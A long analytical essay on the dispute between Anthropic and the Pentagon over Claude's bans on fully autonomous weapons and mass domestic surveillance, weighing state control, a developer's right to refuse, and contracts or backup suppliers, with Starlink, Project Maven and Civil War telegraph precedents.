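Amodei worried that modern AI could transcribe, interpret and combine records the government can buy into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. Michael answered that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Pentagon could not. He also said that domestic surveillance was other agencies' business, not his. In The Republic he described the sticking point as Anthropic's refusal to let the department "bulk-collect public information on people" with its system. Michael thought this practice was lawful, while Amodei thought the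 law had not caught up with it, so an assurance that the Pentagon will obey the law cannot settle their disagreement. Michael's comparison with AI companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company cannot arrest the people it compiles files on.

Another difficulty is that the regulations on autonomous weapons Michael cited are the department's own, and a department can usually rewrite its regulations more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. A ban in a signed contract is harder for one side to change alone. Michael acknowledged that the Pentagon wants some autonomous weapons. He gave the example of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly in space, where no human could pick out a warhead among decoys and fire within 90 seconds. He says Anthropic was amenable on that point.

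Some critics doubt that existing law restrains even the uses both sides accept. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarizes a brief that four human rights and technology groups filed in support of neither party. The groups argued that the Pentagon's semi-autonomous use of AI already puts civilians in unlawful danger, and that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous killing does not address that danger.

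In *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*, retired Army officer Maginnis (2026) rejects a corporate veto as firmly as Hegseth does. But he also wants Congress to require strict constitutional safeguards for AI surveillance of Americans and to write meaningful human control over lethal force into law, which suggests he thinks existing law is insufficient. Michael Horowitz, formerly a senior Pentagon official for AI policy, thought the dispute came down to trust. He is quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use* as saying that Anthropic doubted the Pentagon would always use the technology appropriately, while the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would let it use the technology wherever relevant. New statutes could ease Anthropic's doubt but would do less to ease the Pentagon's.

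### From buying elsewhere to compulsion

Almost nobody in this debate denies that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Anthropic's models. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, though critical of Hegseth, says that a defence secretary could very reasonably have turned down Anthropic's terms. It gives the hypothetical example of Musk, under a future Democratic president, reserving the right to cancel a Starlink contract if he judged that the military was waging an unauthorized war. Few Democrats would then want to depend on him. When Judge Lin first blocked the measures in March, she said that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". Even Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are built into its sensitive systems, a requirement that would not apply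 if the military left them out.

Luckey would go further. He thought the Pentagon could have been "more forceful", and Fortune (2026) reported him saying that a defence company more selective about its customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy", with executives in effect running foreign policy. This would turn the accountability argument into an argument for something like a duty to sell. But even if officials should decide how the army fights, it does not follow that they may decide what every citizen must make for it. Democracies do sometimes compel people to contribute to a war, but normally under a statute and when the need is grave and cannot be met another way.

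The administration contradicted itself on whether the Pentagon had an alternative to Claude. Michael said it had none, while Hegseth told Amodei there were many other vendors and Trump wrote "We don't need it". If Michael was right, there was a case for compelling Anthropic to keep supplying the service for some months, until a rival's model was cleared. Amodei had already offered to help with the move to another vendor.

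AFPI argues for a duty on different grounds. Thayer concedes that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but says that a firm which profits from having its product built into military systems cannot also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's two bans were in the terms from the start, so this complaint is weaker than it would be against a supplier that hid its limits or added new ones after the army had come to rely on it.

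In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson bases his case for state supremacy on power. He argues that international law means only what somebody can enforce, and he applies the same reasoning to companies. If AI is as powerful as Amodei says when he compares it to nuclear weapons, he says, its makers are building a base of power that no government will tolerate. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Wiblin answers that this may predict how governments behave without justifying that behavior. He adds that a government with this fear would have acted against the whole industry rather than singling out one firm over a contract term.

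Punishing Anthropic is even harder to justify by the original argument. Once the Pentagon has replaced Claude, its officials again decide how the military fights, and its commanders no longer depend on Anthropic. A further penalty would only deter other suppliers from asking for limits, and a state that wants several competing suppliers may regret scaring them. A brief published by the Society for the Rule of Law accepts the company's right to configure its product and the Pentagon's right to refuse it, but condemns the designation as punishment.

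### Public ownership

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned AI companies that if they take away everyone's jobs and also appear to be working against the military, the result will be nationalization, according to another report in Fortune (2026). Maginnis thinks the government should own its core military algorithms in any case, rather than lease or subscribe to them. His model is the Manhattan Project, the state programme that built the atomic bomb. He proposes government-controlled research for classified uses and a long-term supply of engineers with security clearances. Most of this would build a public substitute, which would not require taking Anthropic from its shareholders.

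In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders propose taking over the companies for economic reasons that have little to do with command in war. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. The best ones perform much alike, which holds prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers a few months behind give comparable models away. Investors may therefore conclude that the companies will never earn a lasting profit. If the companies then fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over, because the public would still value what they make.

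They would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. Under public control, they say, models could be open, free of advertisers' influence, trained only on properly licensed data, and designed to be useful to society rather than to win the race for artificial general intelligence.

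All of this depends on a market collapse, and Schneier and Sanders say its date is unclear. Public ownership would also give the Pentagon less than Maginnis wants. A laboratory answerable to Congress and committed to "democratic values" might restrict military uses itself. Because a public body would set those restrictions, they should satisfy anyone who objected to unelected executives setting them, but a commander who needed an answer in 90 seconds would be no better off. And if near-equivalents are free within months, as Schneier and Sanders believe, a state can soon replace a firm that refuses, so the military case for owning the firm is weaker.

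A government may not need ownership to have the last word. The Cairo Review's essay describes a range of increasingly strong controls: mandatory reporting, conditions on release, priority access for the state and, at the far end, nationalization. The essay predicts that Washington will stop short of a takeover, barring a crisis, because seizing a leading lab would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly. It lists military dependence among the triggers for tighter control.

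Ownership would not stop the staff from leaving either. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil-service pay and let those who are dissatisfied go elsewhere. That may suit a public laboratory with modest aims, but an army that wants the best model every year would need most of those researchers to stay.

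## The view that a developer may refuse some uses

Anthropic's defenders agree that officers and elected officials command the armed forces, and that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. But they deny that a company that sells to the state must allow every use the law permits, or that the state may punish it for refusing. They give four different arguments for this position, and not all of them support both of Anthropic's bans.

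### What the maker knows about its product

Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. A developer that has trained and tested a model should know better than most customers where it fails. Amodei made this argument to the Pentagon in a 15 January email, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

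Amodei's public refusal of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), was more specific. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected that current frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but he said it had not accepted. The weapons ban therefore depends on a testable claim about the technology, and Anthropic would have to justify the ban again for each new model.

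The Pentagon also knows things that Anthropic does not. It tests each model before deploying it, and it has a better idea of what happens if no machine fires. In Michael's missile scenario, with 90 seconds to act, a model that often makes mistakes might still save more lives than an officer who cannot respond in time. On this view, Anthropic's knowledge obliges it to warn the Pentagon, which should then decide. Amodei answered that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. Warning the buyer does not protect bystanders, who never agreed to the risk, so a maker who expects a product to kill the wrong people has a reason not to sell it for that use.

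Unreliability is a much weaker ground for the surveillance ban than for the weapons ban. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives unreliability as a reason for the weapons ban only. It justifies the surveillance ban on the ground that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, a problem that a flawless model would make worse.

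### The freedom to decline work and say why

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the First Amendment gives no contractor a right to a contract or to its preferred terms, but argues only that the government may not punish a company for holding out for those terms. The brief relies on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's positions in bargaining with a government as speech. It adds that even if Anthropic's refusal counted as conduct rather than speech, the refusal carried an obvious message, which Hegseth showed he understood when he complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric".

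Judge Lin's ruling left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech, as EFF (2026), the digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, acknowledged. There is a case for leaving this open, because almost any contract term on a controversial subject expresses an opinion, and a government that could never hold such a term against a bidder could hardly negotiate.

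Four technology trade associations made another constitutional argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They called Claude an "expressive product" and argued that making a company alter its message could amount to compelled speech. They cited a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates. The argument fits this dispute poorly because dropping two contract terms would not have changed Claude's output. It would work better against an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests.

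A separate moral argument is that people may decline to make something they expect others to misuse, and that they do not obviously lose that freedom by forming a company. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief for Anthropic, even though their employers compete with Anthropic and could expect to gain from its exclusion, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). But a company's conscience is harder to identify than an engineer's. Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, and they may not share Amodei's scruples.

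### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had forced a refusal eight years earlier. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

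Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of that work. In February 2025 Google replaced both bans in its principles with promises of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leave room for military work.

The Pentagon lost a supplier but kept its programme, so Google's employees followed their consciences with little harm to national defence, but did not stop the military from using AI on drone video. Google never had a veto in the sense used here, because the Pentagon had time to find a substitute. Google's bans lasted less than seven years, and the company could delete them without outside approval.

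### A check where the law lags

The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and its attached brief give the fullest account of why "lawful" may be too weak a limit. The two civil liberties groups behind them, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, begin with the trade in location data. Phone apps record where their users go, brokers compile the records, and government agencies buy them. A company called X-Mode paid app developers to embed its tracking code, then sold the data to American military customers. The apps included a weather service and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data.

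A purchased set of phone location records may not include names. Analysts could identify the owners from the address where each phone stays overnight, but matching thousands of phones by hand takes weeks. An AI system can do it in moments and add each person's browsing history and social media posts. An agency could then compile a file on almost anyone from data it already holds, at very little extra cost.

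American law restricts much of this weakly or not at all. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what agencies can demand from communications providers but does not cover data brokers. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains that the ruling is narrow and does not address data an agency has bought. The Pentagon would therefore count all of this buying among "all lawful uses".

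The executive branch can also stretch the law in secret. A statute passed after the attacks of September 2001 let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency read that word to cover records of virtually every phone call in the country, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The ACLU and CDT argue that a contract limited only by law would let government lawyers set the limits again. A ban written into the contract gives those lawyers less room to reinterpret the limits, though they could still dispute what counts as "mass" surveillance.

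Anthropic's ban is a limited check on abuse, even apart from the secrecy that would hide most breaches from the company. Its allies the ACLU and CDT cite reporting that it did not object to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That data may include Americans' messages to foreigners whom the government is monitoring. Anthropic apparently defines mass surveillance more narrowly than its allies do. So far its refusal has mainly drawn attention to the gap in the law. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) took the collapse of the talks as a reason for Congress to act before renewing the government's foreign surveillance powers.

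Some of Anthropic's supporters dislike having to rely on it. EFF complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy to the "whims of private companies" and to closed-door negotiations between a few powerful people. This resembles Michael's complaint about unelected executives, although EFF wants Congress to restrict surveillance and Michael wanted the company to stop restricting it.

The public seems to like limits of this kind. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, said in a statement from his office that "vast majorities" of Americans support Anthropic's two bans. In the YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, respondents favoured company restrictions by nearly two to one, but without the share who were undecided, this does not establish that a majority favoured them. The poll also does not show whether people would still want a company to set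 the limits if Congress were willing to do it.

### What punishment does to other suppliers

The trade associations are less concerned with Anthropic's reasons than with the effect on other companies. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and companies usually sell those on commercial terms, which can include a usage policy. TechNet and the other associations predict that if a dispute over such a policy can end in a national security designation, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

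The designation was already hurting companies that had not refused the Pentagon anything. Contractors had used Claude to write code throughout their products and often could not tell which lines it had written. Some expected to need at least six months to replace it. The associations said contracting officers were demanding compliance within days or weeks, despite the 180-day deadline. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying from Anthropic, these contractors could have kept using Claude as a tool in their own work.

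Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, had joined Microsoft in asking a court to block the designation. A letter signed by former CIA director Michael Hayden and others described such designations as protection against companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", according to Gizmodo.

There is little evidence yet that suppliers are leaving. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and the associations speak for contractors, who have an interest in weak penalties. Companies may be more likely to stay and stop asking for limits, as Judge Henderson feared in her dissent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly expects that AI companies would put their effort into pleasing officials if the government took stakes in them. It points out that the Trump administration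 used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and it fears similar pressure over what AI models tell the public. R Street was writing about ownership, but the power to blacklist a company could produce the same deference.

This argument counts against punishing a company for refusing, but it gives the company no reason to refuse. Someone who thought both of Anthropic's bans were foolish could still accept it.

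### The refusal one deplores

Most of this case would apply equally to Elon Musk. He defended his 2022 refusal to enable Starlink near Crimea by citing the risk of escalation and by saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The second reason is as much a claim of conscience as Amodei's. Musk could add that the law said little about a private network's part in such an attack, and that punishing SpaceX would scare other satellite companies away from countries at war.

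Someone who admires Amodei's refusal and condemns Musk's may just prefer Amodei's cause. That preference doesn't justify letting companies decide, because the next company to refuse may have a worse cause. It might refuse in order to protect its sales in a hostile country or to hurt a government its owner dislikes, and it could describe either motive as principle.

A consistent defender of this view can accept that a freedom to refuse would protect detestable refusals, just as freedom of speech protects detestable speakers. The state would then have to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could do that after Google left Project Maven, but Ukraine had no other network to use for the strike it had prepared in 2022.

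Expertise is a better way to distinguish the two men. Amodei was judging whether his own company's product worked, while Musk was judging how Russia would respond to an attack, which a satellite operator has no special knowledge of. But this distinction defends only Amodei's weapons ban. His refusal to allow mass surveillance was a political judgement, as Musk's decision was, and people may trust the politics of one man but not the other.

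Anthropic relies most on the difference between a limit announced in advance and a decision made during an operation. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the two bans concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A commander who knows the limits beforehand can plan around them or buy a second system. The company sets its rule before it knows which operation the rule will affect, so it cannot easily favour one side or raise its price when the customer is desperate.

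The distinction is less clear once a company considers exceptions. Musk says Starlink was already inactive around Crimea, so he could say that he, too, had kept to an existing limit when he refused an emergency request to activate it. The exceptions requested by telephone that Michael described, and Anthropic disputes, would have worked in much the same way. Whoever answers such a call makes an operational decision, even if the company published its rule long before. A company could avoid such calls by defining every exception in advance, but it would then face the problem Michael raised about unforeseen emergencies.

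## The view that contracts and substitutes should settle the matter

Buyers of complicated services know Michael's trouble with unforeseen emergencies, and economists have studied it since at least the 1970s. Some writers on defence and AI conclude that a state should spend less time arguing over who should make the final decision and more on ordinary precautions. It can write the duties it needs into contracts before a war, keep more than one supplier able to do the job, and build a public system to fall back on. A refusal would then be a nuisance the state could absorb without first settling whether the firm was right.

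### Hold-up, and the contract that cannot list everything

Before signing a contract, a buyer can make several bidders compete. After signing, it trains its staff on the winner's product, builds other equipment around it and stops paying for alternatives. The supplier can then demand more than it could have at the start, up to the buyer's cost of switching. Economists call this hold-up, and SpaceX's reported price rise during the operations against Iran is a clear example.

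Buyers can do the same to suppliers. Anthropic had already adapted Claude for national security work when the Pentagon told it to drop its two bans. Anthropic could refuse because, unlike a firm that sells only to the military, it had plenty of other customers.

A complete contract would prevent hold-up by stating what each side owes in every situation, but nobody can list every wartime use in advance. Even agreed wording leaves room for dispute. Axe (2026) recounts in *Europe* that Musk eventually justified the October speed limits by saying that Ukraine had used Starlink for offensive rather than defensive missions, which Ukrainian officials denied. An interceptor drone sent to destroy an attacking drone could arguably count as either.

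Much depends on who decides the cases the contract leaves out. Economists call this power residual control, and it normally belongs to the asset's owner. The fight over "all lawful uses" was largely about residual control, because a general permission leaves unlisted cases to the Pentagon, while a list of approved uses leaves them to the firm. Anthropic's final position was much closer to the Pentagon's than the quarrel suggested, because it let the Pentagon decide everything outside the two bans.

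### When a state should own the service

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny use this idea to ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their main example is a prison. Whoever runs it can put effort into cutting costs, which tends to lower quality, and into improving quality. The contract cannot specify either kind of change. If *e* is the effort spent on cutting costs and *i* the effort spent on quality, society's net gain is

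c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

where c is the money saved, b the resulting damage to quality, and β the value of the quality improvements after paying for them.

A private owner keeps all the savings from cutting costs (c) and bears none of the resulting loss in quality (b), so it cuts costs too far. It must bargain with the government to be paid for improving quality, and the model assumes that they split the gain (β) equally. Because the owner receives only half the gain, it improves quality too little. A public manager needs the government's consent both to cut costs and to improve quality, which prevents harmful cuts. But the manager gets at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government can hire someone else to carry it out, so public managers put too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality.

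The better arrangement depends on which distortion does more harm. Private ownership is better when cutting costs barely hurts quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives to innovate. Public ownership is better when the damage to quality is nearly as large as the savings, and either innovation matters little or public managers are about as good at it as private ones. In the model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower.

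Hart and colleagues favor private contractors for weapons production, because innovation is "enormously important" and a contract can require a weapon to pass measurable performance tests. They favor keeping foreign policy in government hands, because governments keep changing their minds and would have to pay a contractor to go along with every change. In theory a government could recover those payments in advance by auctioning the contract for a very large sum, but the contractor may not have enough money to pay it.

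They would also keep the armed forces public. Their extreme example is a company that owns a country's nuclear weapons and threatens to withhold them in an emergency unless the government pays. Public ownership does not remove the danger, since generals sometimes attempt coups. But a government can dismiss a general early if it suspects him, whereas it would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, which might be too late.

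A frontier model is like a weapon in that designing one depends heavily on innovation and a buyer can test much of the result, but its uses in war are about as unpredictable as foreign policy. This suggests leaving development to private firms while the state controls the copies it uses, which is roughly how Claude Gov worked. The firm still decides whether to supply the next model, and the D.C. Circuit was worried about that power.

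The theory fits refusals of conscience badly. In the formal model, the two sides always agree to any change that is worth more than it costs, so hold-up transfers money and discourages useful effort without stopping the service. But Amodei and Musk both gave reasons for refusing that a higher price would not have addressed. If a supplier will not agree at any price, the state needs another one that can do the work.

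### Duties to agree in peacetime

Lunić, a retired naval captain, thinks contracts should cover political refusal of service. A Ukrainian summary of his column, *У кого в руках «перемикач»* (2026), lists the terms he wants: when a service must be activated in a crisis, where the customer may use it, and how the customer can move its data elsewhere. Such a clause for Crimea would at least have settled whether Ukraine was entitled to service there in 2022.

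Lunić also wants armed forces to rehearse losing the cooperation of the company that runs a network, as well as losing the network itself. When a satellite link fails, the operator's engineers help restore it, but an operator that has refused service won't provide that help and may also stop supplying updates and spare terminals. A rehearsal would also test the backup supplier.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes further terms for AI companies that receive public money, computing power or other support. The companies would have to keep critical public services running, grant the state access rights, and place safety documents or essential model infrastructure in escrow, where a third party holds a copy and releases it when an agreed event occurs. Kalash is thinking of a developer that runs out of money, but the parties could also make a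 refusal the agreed event. The state would then have the model as it was on the day of deposit, which would fall further behind newer models each month.

These terms can also be hard to enforce, because courts are slow and a foreign customer may have to sue in the firm's home state. Customers must then rely on the firm's concern for its reputation. Vivdych (2026), in *EU defense commissioner*, reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, has warned that Starlink could lose trust if it breaks contracts that European countries pay for. But Axe says no other satellite service compares with Starlink, so the threat worries SpaceX less than it would worry a firm with close competitors. Contracts are therefore most valuable to customers who can switch to another provider.

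### Control without ownership

Governments can also obtain much of what a contract would give them through regulation and part-ownership. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, predict that the US government will prefer these methods to a single "Manhattan Project for AI". They describe thirteen groups of measures, most of which run from light oversight to near-ownership. The government might require approval for large training runs, take a seat on a lab's board, or station permanent liaison officers in labs, as nuclear regulators do in power plants. It might also demand a "golden share", which lets its holder block major decisions.

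They think a full takeover is unlikely because private competition has given the United States its lead, the companies involved are worth trillions of dollars, and milder measures would probably satisfy the government's security concerns. This is a forecast, and they say they do not recommend the milder measures. They also do not rule out a full takeover. In one scenario, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology start-up whose AI has made it easy to design targeted viruses.

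The label covers measures ranging from contracts and routine oversight to compulsion. Readers objected that contracts and routine oversight are hardly nationalization of any kind, and one of the two agreed that the term fits many individual measures poorly. An example of compulsion comes from a scenario about an arms race with China, in which Washington requires labs to devote substantial resources to military AI. Luckey might welcome that requirement, but Amodei would not.

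Most of these measures are better at blocking a company's actions than at compelling them, which limits their use to a state facing a refusal. A golden share might let the state block the sale of a company to foreigners, but it would not make reluctant engineers train a model for the army. Replying to another reader of *Soft Nationalization*, one of its authors remarked that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. Washington already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5 per cent stake. Kalash wants the state to hold such stakes passively, with limited or no voting rights and no say over what models produce, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has a conflict of interest. A passive stake would not help the state overcome a refusal, so it would have to rely on the contract for protection.

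### What a substitute is worth: an invented example

A simple calculation shows how much a state should pay to protect itself. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a firm withdraws a service worth *v* a month, a full substitute will be ready in *T* months, and until then a stopgap provides a share *s* of the original value. The loss is

L = v × T × (1 − s)

A standby system that costs *C* and would prevent the whole loss, *L*, is worth buying if the chance of a refusal times *L* is more than *C*.

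| | Close rivals exist | A rival takes years to build |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value, v | 10 | 10 |
| Months until a full substitute, T | 6 | 24 |
| Share the stopgap provides, s | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Loss from a refusal, L | 18 | 192 |
| Most a standby is worth at a 10% chance of refusal | 1.8 | 19.2 |

The service is equally valuable in both columns, yet the loss in the second is more than ten times the loss in the first. A state therefore learns little about its exposure from a service's importance alone. A modest stopgap can also reduce the loss more than a faster replacement. In the second column, raising s from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts the loss from 192 to 72, while halving the wait to 12 months cuts it only to 96.

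Europe's position in satellite communications looks like the second column, or worse. SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit. Axe reports that the French operator Eutelsat has fewer than 700 and plans to have 1,300 by 2030. Axe also reports that the EU-backed IRIS² programme will cost $15.6 billion and begin launching satellites in 2029. Ukraine may get access to GOVSATCOM, the EU's shared satellite service for governments, in 2027, but Vivdych reports that Kubilius rates it below IRIS².

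At a 10% chance of refusal, IRIS² would pay for itself as insurance alone only if a refusal would cost Europe more than $156 billion. That test is too strict, because the satellites will carry traffic every day even if nobody refuses, and because 10% looks low after October 2026. But the money could instead go to long-range missiles and defences against ballistic missiles, which Axe points out Europe is also short of. Frontier AI probably belongs nearer the first column, if rival models are as close in practice as their test scores suggest.

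The formula values every month equally, but a service may be worth more in the week of an offensive than in the rest of the year, and a state that loses the war in the second month gains nothing from a substitute in the sixth. The formula also treats the chance of refusal as fixed. Firms are more likely to object to the riskiest operations, which may be the ones that matter most. A working standby also makes refusal less likely, because a supplier that wants a higher price gains nothing by threatening a customer who can leave. Because of these two assumptions, the formula probably understates what a standby is worth.

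On the other side, the formula assumes that the firm withdraws everything. Anthropic's bans covered only two uses, so v should include only the value of those uses. A standby AI system would also need regular replacement to stay useful, so C is a recurring cost. Most important for anyone who sides with Amodei, the formula counts every refusal as a loss, but the state may be better off if a firm stops an illegal or disastrous operation.

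### Several suppliers and a public model

The cheapest backup is usually a second firm that already works for the state, which is what Michael wanted when he brought in OpenAI and xAI. A second firm protects the Pentagon only if the two firms would not refuse the same request and do not both depend on the same third company. The second condition is hard to meet in AI. Google and Amazon, for example, rent computing power to AI developers and also own parts of Anthropic.

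Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the law to separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, and to require each to serve all customers without favouritism. They cite the precedent of American railways, which could not own the coal companies whose coal they carried because they would have favoured their own coal. A duty to serve all customers would make it harder for a developer to turn away a government it disliked, but it might not affect a ban on mass surveillance that applied to every customer.

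They use "public AI" to mean both regulation and a system that the government owns and runs alongside the private ones, with its own data centres, models and expert staff. They were already citing Starlink as a warning in 2024, and wrote of "the quite real prospect" that a contractor would withhold critical services over a political difference. They argue that even if only public bodies could use the government's system, private suppliers would charge less and deliver on time because they would know the state could do the work itself.

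Existing American programmes fall well short of this. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power, relies on contributions from the dominant AI firms. A private contractor developed and operated a Pentagon platform for building military AI, which runs on a private cloud. Neither programme could protect the government if the companies it depends on refused to cooperate. Other governments have programmes too. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study by Sitaraman and Karun Parek, with case studies from nine countries. The study sorts public AI programmes into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Outsourced provision would leave the state exposed to the same firms.

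Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, thinks the plan for public AI is hopeless. *A critique of the call for public AI* argues that the government cannot hire AI experts cheaply by appealing to their sense of mission, and cannot build its own copy of what a whole industry has built. It also argues that the state doesn't need to own every layer, since the Department of Energy's supercomputers have served American science for decades with contractors doing much of the work. Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical product from the government over politics, and could not imagine a successful company doing so, because the damage would outlast any president. Sixteen months later, Anthropic provided a partial example.

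Lockwood is probably right that a government laboratory would struggle to match the best private models, but a backup does not have to. In the invented example, a stopgap that did 70% of the job removed most of the loss. A government could get partway to such a stopgap by running a freely available model on its own machines. It would still need people who could adapt the model to military work and keep it secure, and here Lockwood's doubts about hiring are more convincing.

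This view offers less to a state that already depends on a supplier when the dispute begins. Ukraine could not have built a satellite network in October 2026, and a poor country may never be able to afford one. Substitutes also favour the supplier's freedom less than they first appear to, because a state with a good backup loses little by respecting a refusal but also loses little by blacklisting the firm. Such a state therefore still needs rules about punishment.

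### Where the three views part

Some people favor state control, some favor a developer's right to refuse, and others favor relying on contracts and substitutes. They disagree partly over values, which history cannot settle. They also make different assumptions about what works, and past disputes can test several of these.

1. **Does seizure preserve the service?** A state with the last word needs a way to use it when a firm will not give in. If the staff keep working under government orders, seizure provides one. If they leave, the state has a network or a model that it cannot maintain, and should have bought a substitute.
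2. **Can licences secure it?** A government can attach conditions when it lets a company land a cable or open a station. That is cheaper than ownership, but the conditions may mean little at the far end of the cable.
3. **What ends a dominant firm's terms?** Those who trust in substitutes expect competitors to do it. If it has usually taken a treaty, a war or a forced sale, several suppliers may not be enough.
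4. **Does payment buy control?** A large customer may get priority, or it may only get a larger bill. The answer matters most to client states, which have little besides money to bargain with.
5. **What does the law allow?** A government that can lawfully compel a developer to supply a model has less need of a backup. If it can compel delivery but not retraining, the developer keeps much of its power over the next model.
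6. **Is AI alike?** Cables, transmitters and satellites are hard to duplicate and wear out slowly. A model can be copied in hours and may be outdated within a year, which makes a refusal easier to survive at first and harder to ignore later.

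## Does taking over the lines work? American telegraphs and telephones, 1861–1919

The American government has taken over the country's telegraph lines twice, in 1862 and in 1918, and the lines kept working both times. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the state to have final control, but the companies' own managers mostly kept running the lines under government orders, and neither takeover began because a company had refused to carry the army's messages.

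### The law of 1862 and the Military Telegraph

The Union army had no telegraph corps when the Civil War began in April 1861. The War Department borrowed operators from the Pennsylvania Railroad, and the American Telegraph Company built the first military lines around Washington at its own expense and waited months to be repaid. That autumn the department appointed Anson Stager, the general superintendent of Western Union, to organize what became the US Military Telegraph.

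An act of Congress approved on January 31, 1862, let President Lincoln take possession of any or all telegraph lines when he judged that public safety required it. He could put their staff under military control, and in areas of rebellion anyone who obstructed the government's use of the lines could be court-martialed and sentenced to death. Commissioners would assess what the government owed the owners. The power to operate the lines would lapse once it was no longer needed to suppress the rebellion.

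Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, used the act within a month. In his order of 25 February, he took military possession of every telegraph line in the country but said the government did not intend to interfere with the companies' ordinary affairs or private business. Stager became military superintendent of all the lines, and Edward Sanford, president of the American Telegraph Company, took charge of censoring messages. The companies kept their property and paying customers, and in return they gave government messages priority and tolerated the censorship.

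Stager's organization added the lines the armies needed, following the troops into the South and running wire from field headquarters to the nearest commercial line. It had put up roughly 15,000 miles of wire by the end of the war. The operators were civilians paid by the Quartermaster's Department. They answered to Stanton's office rather than to the generals whose messages they sent, and only they held the ciphers. Even though the government ran this telegraph, an operator could refuse a general. Early in 1864 Ulysses S. Grant ordered his operator, Samuel Beckwith, to share the cipher with a staff officer. Beckwith gave way only when Grant threatened to punish him. The War Department then dismissed Beckwith, and reinstated him only after Grant took the blame.

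Stanton rarely had to send soldiers to a telegraph office, but he did in May 1864, after two New York newspapers printed a forged presidential proclamation. Troops occupied offices of the Independent Telegraph Company and detained its operators, though the company was later found to have had no part in the forgery. The threat was enough for the larger companies, whose managers knew that the president could lawfully take their lines if they refused a request, and who kept a business that the war had made very profitable by cooperating. We can only guess how much the threat added, because the large companies had been helping before the act was passed.

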